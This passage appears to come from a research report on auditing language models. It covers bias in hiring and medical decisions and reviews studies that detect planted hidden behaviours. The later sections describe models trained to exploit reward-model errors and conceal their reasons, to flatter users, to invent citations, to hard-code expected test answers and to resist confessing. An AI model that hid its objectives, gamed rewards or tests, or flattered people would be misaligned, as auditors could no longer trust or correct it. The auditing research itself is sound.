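The researchers chose directions that separate groups of people in other texts, without using the hiring decisions. When an edit along those directions closes the hiring gap, the most likely reason is that the decision depended on information about race or gender. If they had trained a direction to close the gap on these CVs, they might have found one that changes the decision without representing race, possibly through a dormant pathway.

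The same argument applies to the colleges. A direction learned from scenarios about Black and White people has no obvious connection to Georgetown's prestige, yet editing it reduced the gap between colleges. The result doesn't identify where in the network the information affects the decision, because the researchers edited every layer. An auditor who repeats the test should also edit random directions as a control.

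In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) trained their edit on the models' decisions. They gave two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, short invented profiles of university and job applicants. In the admissions task, Gemma accepted 62% of applicants with White names and 50% of those with Black names. To calculate their bias score, they took the standard deviation of the decisions on each profile across four racial groups of names, multiplied it by 100, and averaged the results over all profiles. The score ranges from 0, when the name makes no difference, to 50.

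They used distributed alignment search to find a 500-dimensional "race subspace" in Gemma's 2,048-dimensional activations at the last token. Copying this part of the activation from one applicant's run to another's had the same result as swapping their names in up to 85% of tests. To reduce bias, they replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average across races. This cut the bias score by 57% in admissions. In hiring, it cut the score by 38% when they used a subspace trained on job applications.

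They then tested the admissions subspace on other prompts. The controls were deleting 500 random dimensions and averaging the whole activation. The table gives the control with the lower bias score, leaving out one that made Gemma reject everybody:

| Prompt | Bias score before | After averaging race | Control | Acceptance rate before and after averaging race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, original format | 13.5 | 5.8 | 11.9 | 55%, 60% |
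| Hiring | 7.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 66%, 70% |
| Admissions, as a bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | 6.5 | 41%, 4% |
| Admissions, with race stated | 22.3 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 54%, 74% |

The edit transferred to hiring, but deleting random dimensions worked nearly as well there. With the bulleted list, the bias score fell mainly because Gemma rejected almost everyone, so an auditor should report the acceptance rate next to the gap. In Llama, the edit failed in hiring and didn't transfer usefully to other prompts.

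Karvonen and Marks's directions may have transferred better than the other study's because their models were much larger, because they edited every layer and token, or because they used one direction per attribute instead of 500 dimensions fitted to one template. Neither study tested which of these differences matters.

They also found biases in opposite directions, so an auditor can't assume the direction in advance. More recently, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications each and found that the direction of racial bias reversed between model generations.

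### When race or gender is relevant

In hiring, the researchers counted any systematic difference in the model's decisions on otherwise identical CVs as bias. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, state the principle behind this. An attribute is irrelevant to competence if, among people with the same profession and education, it shouldn't change a rational assessor's estimate of their competence. They count race, gender and socioeconomic status as irrelevant, but not whether someone is a child or an adult.

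A model that scores identical CVs equally may still be unfair. *PopResume* (2026) separates the ways a demographic attribute can affect a CV's score. A name might lower the score directly, or members of a group might score lower because fewer of them have a certain degree. Swapping names leaves the degree unchanged, so it measures only the direct effect. Whether the indirect effect is unfair depends partly on whether the job requires the degree.

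The distinction is harder to draw in medicine because some conditions are more common in some groups. For this reason, Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, reject demographic parity as a general aim. Demographic parity requires a model to give positive answers at the same rate for every race. Uterine fibroids, for example, are more common among Black women, so equal rates of diagnosis could be wrong. But if a doctor asks what evidence one patient's notes contain for fibroids, the patient's race shouldn't change the answer.

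Ahsan and Wallace used sparse autoencoder features to look for racial bias in two Gemma 2 models. The feature that best predicted whether a patient was Black responded to words such as "African-American", but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. When they increased this feature, the share of patients judged at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the 2B model and 80 in the 9B model. Increasing the corresponding features for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points. The models' explanations never mentioned race.

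The researchers describe this as changing only the patient's race. But the feature also responds to violence and drug use, so increasing it may have introduced those ideas too. A more direct test is to add the patient's race to the notes. In five such tests, the models' "Yes" minus "No" scores differed between races by 0.15 to 0.51 logits. One of those differences favoured Black patients, whom the 2B model was more likely to give pain medication.

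Removing the race features helped substantially only in an artificial task. When the models wrote descriptions of imaginary patients with cocaine abuse, removing one feature reduced the share of Black patients from 88% to 46%, while an anti-bias instruction reduced it to 64%. On the five tests with realistic notes or scenarios, removing seven to nine features left three of the racial gaps unchanged and reduced the other two by 0.05 logits or less. The instruction significantly reduced four of the five gaps but overcorrected on cocaine abuse.

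Information about race may be spread too widely across the network for a few features to capture. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, found that information about gender was concentrated in middle MLP layers, where patching changed predictions such as the risk of depression. Information about race was more spread out and harder to change. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) also describes information about race and ethnicity as distributed.

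### Groups that differ inside the model but not in its decisions

Fuentes and Mueller also studied hiring, with the same 111 CVs. They built an "expertise" direction from statements by experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and statements by beginners. Adding this direction to Gemma 2 2B's activations raised its hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 25%. Candidates' positions along the direction differed by race and gender, but hiring rates did not differ significantly.

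The researchers conclude that behavioural tests can miss bias inside a model. But the internal differences they found may be too small to affect any decision, since they showed only that larger, artificial changes do. In Llama 3 8B, rejected candidates often scored higher on expertise than accepted ones, so the model must have relied on something else. An auditor who finds an internal difference should also compare the "Yes" minus "No" scores and repeat the name swaps with a more selective prompt.

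Karvonen and Marks counted the race and gender features that influenced each model's decision under simple prompts, and tried to use that count to predict which models would become biased. The correlation was suggestive, but they had few models. Their attempt to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

### What a linear edit can miss

Moving everyone to the midpoint can leave some linear information about their group. In the two-entry example, the edit changes the group averages from (4, 3) and (1, 1) to (2.98, 1.64) and (2.02, 2.36). These match along $u$ but still differ in another direction, because dividing by $\sigma$ turned $u$ away from the original difference. A later layer could use this remaining difference. Karvonen and Marks cite LEACE, a method that removes all linear information by making the groups' averages identical.

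Two groups' activations can have the same average and still differ in other ways. Suppose half of one group's activations lie at −1 along some direction and half at 1, while the other group's all lie at 0. Both averages are 0, so a linear edit has nothing to remove, but an MLP could still distinguish the groups by their distance from 0.

The CV may also contain cues that the learned direction doesn't cover. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) added details such as languages, hobbies and volunteering to 100 anonymised CVs to suggest four ethnicities and two genders in Singapore. The 18 models tested could often infer the group and favoured cues associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Asking for explanations sometimes seemed to increase the bias. A hobby can suggest class as well as ethnicity, so an edit based on names might remove only part of its effect.

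### A hiring audit from start to finish

This audit and its numbers are invented. An employer uses an open model to screen applicants for IT support jobs. In the prompt, the employer describes the company and asks for outstanding candidates only. One applicant complains that the model favours women.

The auditor runs 200 CVs through the employer's prompt, each once under a woman's name and once under a man's name of the same token length. The model recommends 92 candidates under the women's names and 76 under the men's, a gap of 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 13.4. Its decision changes on 32 CVs, 24 times in the woman's favour and 8 times in the man's.

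She uses 100 of the CVs to explore the model and keeps the other 100 for testing. She finds a gender direction by comparing activations on short stories about men and women that never mention work. A probe along this direction identifies the gender of 95% of unseen names, though the model may not use that information. She predicts that moving the gender projection to the midpoint will close at least half of the gap in scores, while the same edit along random directions will close less than a tenth.

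| Measurement on the 100 test CVs | Average gap in "Yes" minus "No" score |
|---|---|
| Women's against men's names, employer's prompt | 0.40 |
| The same, with a short prompt | 0.36 |
| Largest gap between two names of the same gender | 0.09 |
| Women's against men's names, gender moved to the midpoint | 0.06 |
| The same edit along random directions | 0.39 |

Both predictions hold. With the short prompt, the model recommends 95 candidates under women's names and 93 under men's. The gap in scores is almost as large as the one under the employer's prompt, but a count of decisions would have missed it. The auditor also checks that the edit hasn't damaged the model's judgement of qualifications. Deleting a required certificate from the CVs lowers the score by 1.20 before the edit and by 1.14 after it.

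To find the components that carry the effect, she uses attribution patching on the first 100 CVs and confirms the leading candidates with exact patches. Three heads stand out. On the test CVs, she copies their outputs at the last token from the woman's run into the man's. This raises the score by 0.24, which is the heads' indirect effect. She then runs each CV under the woman's name while holding the three heads at their values from the man's run. The score is 0.18 higher than under the man's name, which is the direct effect.

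The two effects add up to 0.42, close to the total of 0.40, so the heads' contribution seems to depend little on what the name changes elsewhere. Groups of three random heads have an average indirect effect of 0.01. She can report that these three heads account for about 60% of the name's effect on this prompt, and that the rest goes through paths she hasn't identified.

The employer proposes to hide names and pronouns. Some evidence supports this, since *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that removing names from Japanese CVs eliminated nearly all the preference for women in five models. But some applicants list a women's or men's hockey club. When the auditor removes the names and pronouns and varies only the club, the gap is 0.15, and her gender edit reduces it only to 0.10. The employer would have to hide the clubs too, and the auditor should test other details in the CVs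 that might suggest gender.

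## Do internal tools reveal more than testing outputs?

In the invented hiring audit, swapping names was enough to find the bias. The employer could have decided to hide the names without knowing which attention heads carried their effect. Since 2025, three sizeable experiments have tested whether internal tools lead auditors to conclusions they would otherwise miss.

### Four teams and a planted objective

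Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a blind test. One group of researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high scores from a reward model, a model that grades a chatbot's answers during training. They invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate, and taught Haiku about them with made-up documents. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and to hide its reasons.

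Four other teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. After an open-ended search, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded. They had access to a sample of the training data, and their breakthrough was finding the documents about reward models. The fourth team had no access to the data and failed. The teams also had different levels of access to the model, so the missing data may not be the only reason it failed.

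The teams chatted with the model, asked it to rate its own personality and wrote the first words of its replies to draw out secrets. Some also searched sparse autoencoder features, which produced the fastest success. One researcher found the crucial documents in 90 minutes by prompting the model with a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looking through the active features.

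Anthropic later found that searching the training data by meaning, with the same sentence, retrieved those documents just as well. But this search failed when the researchers started from a bad output. Searching with an omelette recipe to which the model had added chocolate returned only other recipes. The features active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward-model errors, and switching these on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. The recipe case is closer to an audit of a named failure, which also starts from a bad output.

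### Activations described in words

Two newer tools describe activations in sentences. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as what language the text is in. A natural-language autoencoder needs no question. It consists of two models: a verbalizer $V$ describes an activation $h$ in words, and a reconstructor $R$ tries to recreate the activation from that description alone. Training reduces the error

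$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) found that the autoencoders' descriptions of activations often contain false details about the prompt. According to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), training doesn't prevent this because it doesn't penalize a false detail that leaves the reconstruction unchanged. General themes are more reliable than specific claims, and claims that recur at several tokens are more likely to be true. Activation oracles have a different weakness, since rewording a question could shift their test scores by about 10%.

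Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then repeated the auditing game with AI agents in place of human teams. Agents with a natural-language autoencoder could find the planted objective without any training data. Sparse autoencoders trained on generic text didn't reliably help. In earlier work, agents had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents, so the 90-minute success may have depended on what that team's autoencoder was trained on.

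The new result also has complications. The verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented documents, and its descriptions may draw on that as well as on the activation. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals. The tool mainly helped the agents connect a behaviour to its cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of bad behaviours they found.

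Describing every token takes a lot of compute. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when looking for descriptions that mention a threat, such as instructions hidden in a document, describing 5% of the tokens worked nearly as well as describing them all on three of four datasets. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tests whether the descriptions reveal things like a hint misleading the model, and finds that long training can make them worse at some of these tasks.

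### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on a much larger scale in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests. For each behaviour, they trained four models, which learned it either from example conversations or from documents describing it, and then received either milder or stronger training against confessing.

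The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always converse with the model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had an extra tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. With 16 runs per model, each configuration had 896 runs. When the researchers released the benchmark in March 2026, they reported success rates of about 37% for conversation alone and above 50% for the best tools. A later version of the paper gives slightly different figures:

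| Tool added to conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only outputs, and in each, a second language model generated many different prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques scored 34.5–35.0%, no better than conversation, so the gain came from testing a wider range of prompts.

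Five tools used the model's internals: sparse autoencoder features, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| Behaviour learned from | Training against confession | Change from conversation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Milder | Less than 1 point |
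| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Honesty steering lowers these averages. The published figures imply that the other four internal tools averaged 38–39%, slightly better than conversation and far below the best output-based tools.

In some cases, internal tools helped the agent find a behaviour it usually missed through conversation alone. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, in 8 with sparse autoencoder features and in 14 with an activation oracle. Features related to AI governance prompted the agent to ask about policy. However, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with each of two output-based tools. This was one of the 12 models the researchers had used to develop their tools, so these success rates may be higher than an auditor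 could expect on a new model.

Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the internal tools helped the agent find this. When the agent had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in at least 14 of 16 runs.

### Why good evidence didn't produce right answers

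Some tools produced useful evidence when the researchers tested them separately but didn't help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons:

1. **Agents underused the tools.** In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it.
2. **Noise distracted them.** Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and agents spent their time on these false leads.
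3. **They failed to form the right hypothesis.** One model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. Its active features referred to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but agents asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

A more capable investigator might do better on all three counts. Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the researchers ran the study.

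### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

If a developer has fine-tuned an open model, an auditor can compare it with the original. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests two such comparisons on AuditBench. The first subtracts one model's weights from the other's and breaks each matrix of differences into simple parts, ordered by size:

$$W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

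Keeping only the largest component, $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}$, isolates the strongest change from fine-tuning. This substantially improved on earlier methods for models trained on documents, but hardly helped for models trained on conversations.

The second comparison uses only the scores that the two models give to possible next tokens. It exaggerates the differences between these scores, so words that the tuned model would almost never produce start to appear. Its results matched those of the weight comparison. It also worked without the original model, when the researchers compared against a version given a safety prompt. Here too, the internal method had no clear advantage over comparing outputs. Researchers are also applying the newer tools to such comparisons, as in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

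In the hiring audit, the auditor would first run the same 200 pairs of CVs through the original model. If the gap appears only after fine-tuning, she can ask to see the fine-tuning data. If both models have the gap, comparing their weights is unlikely to explain it, because the comparison shows only how the models differ.

### Predicting what a prompt edit will do

Researchers had planted all the behaviours in those tests. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, instead used behaviours that arose naturally. Their system, CHIVE, uses an AI agent that looks for unexpected replies, mostly to prompts from real users, then edits the prompts to find out what causes those replies. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a function called "randomNum" with parameters named "max" and "min". The names are misleading because the function can return numbers above "max".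 Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 replies, but in only one of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

The researchers turned these experiments into a test for a second agent, the predictor. It saw the original conversation and a description of one edit, and had to estimate the chance that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, they used only edits that had changed the frequency by at least 50 points or by at most 15. The predictor couldn't run the edited prompt. In some conditions, it could make up to five queries to one of three tools that read the model's activations.

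These are the AUROCs for 1,294 edits to Gemma's prompts, with three different models as the predictor:

| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two tools made Gemini's much worse. The result was the same on a second model, Qwen3-8B. Allowing more queries or showing more tokens didn't help either.

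Karvonen and colleagues examined the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions to find out why. The tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but both were already in the conversation given to the predictor. The predictor needed evidence of whether one caused the other. The descriptions stated that causal link for only three of 479 edits that changed the behaviour. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of the edits that changed the behaviour and 30% of those that didn't, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could infer from the conversation.

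The predictor, Opus, was more likely to say that an edit would have no effect when it had descriptions from the natural-language autoencoder. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't matter and fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did. In one case, a model asked about the streaming site Twitch filled in the channel name "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the descriptions referred to famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

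The researchers offer several possible explanations. Activations may not contain the causal link, in which case auditors would need to examine weights or circuits. Or activations may contain the link, but the current tools, or the agents using them, fail to extract it.

They also point out that most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, and that a more complex behaviour like deceiving a grader might show up more clearly in the activations. Anyone who can query the model could answer the test questions by running the edit, but developers mostly use these tools where no such check exists. Anthropic, for example, tried activation oracles in its safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Karvonen and colleagues still recommend treating causal claims based on such readings as only suggestive. They add that most published case studies don't compare the tool's findings with what a careful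 reader could learn from the transcript.

### How much carries over to a named failure?

AuditBench tested open search, which is harder than auditing a known failure because the investigator first has to find out what the model does wrong. But AuditBench was easier in another way, because fine-tuning a model to have one odd behaviour tends to leave traces unrelated to the prompt, such as features about AI regulation that activate when nobody has mentioned it. A model that wrongly says "Milan" probably has no trace that is as easy to notice.

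In one published case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from a known failure, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied. The researchers then suspected, and found, training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated reply.

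Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the tool was needed. They described the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked each ten times for five possible causes. One model listed bad training data of this kind among its first three suggestions in all ten attempts, and the other did so in six. This shows that the hypothesis was easy to think of, but the tool may still have helped the researchers pick it out from the alternatives, and nobody measured how long they would have taken without it.

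CHIVE is the closest of the three experiments to the birthplace and hiring audits, but an auditor can answer its question directly by editing the prompt. It also kept only behaviours that some prompt edit could explain, so it provides little evidence about failures that no edit explains. Reading the transcript may work less well for hiring bias, because the models' written reasoning didn't mention race or gender, though swapping names would still expose the bias.

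None of the three tested activation patching. Anthropic switched features on and off and AuditBench included steering, but neither compared auditors with and without the ability to copy activations between matched prompts. CHIVE excluded patching on purpose, because a predictor that could change activations could approximate the experiment it was supposed to predict. The results give auditors good reason to distrust causal explanations based on observation alone, but they don't show whether patching is worth the effort.

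### A fairer test

A fair test would give two groups of auditors the same model, named failures, and budget of time and computing. Both groups could edit prompts and sample as many answers as the budget allows. Only one group could also read and patch activations, or use methods that need gradients, such as contrastive attribution. Most of the failures should have arisen naturally, but a few should be planted ones whose causes the organisers know.

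The organisers would then need a score that doesn't favour either group's kind of evidence. They could ask each group to predict which unseen prompts the model will fail on, and to propose a repair. They would test the repairs on fresh prompts and check that the model's other answers haven't got worse. A third group could receive patching results from unrelated prompts. If it did as well as the group with real results, the benefit would come from something other than the information in those results.

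The test would also have to be large. Suppose auditors who test outputs find a working repair for 50% of failures, and patching raises this to 65%. Each group would then need to audit about 170 failures to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or somewhat fewer if the organisers compare the groups failure by failure.
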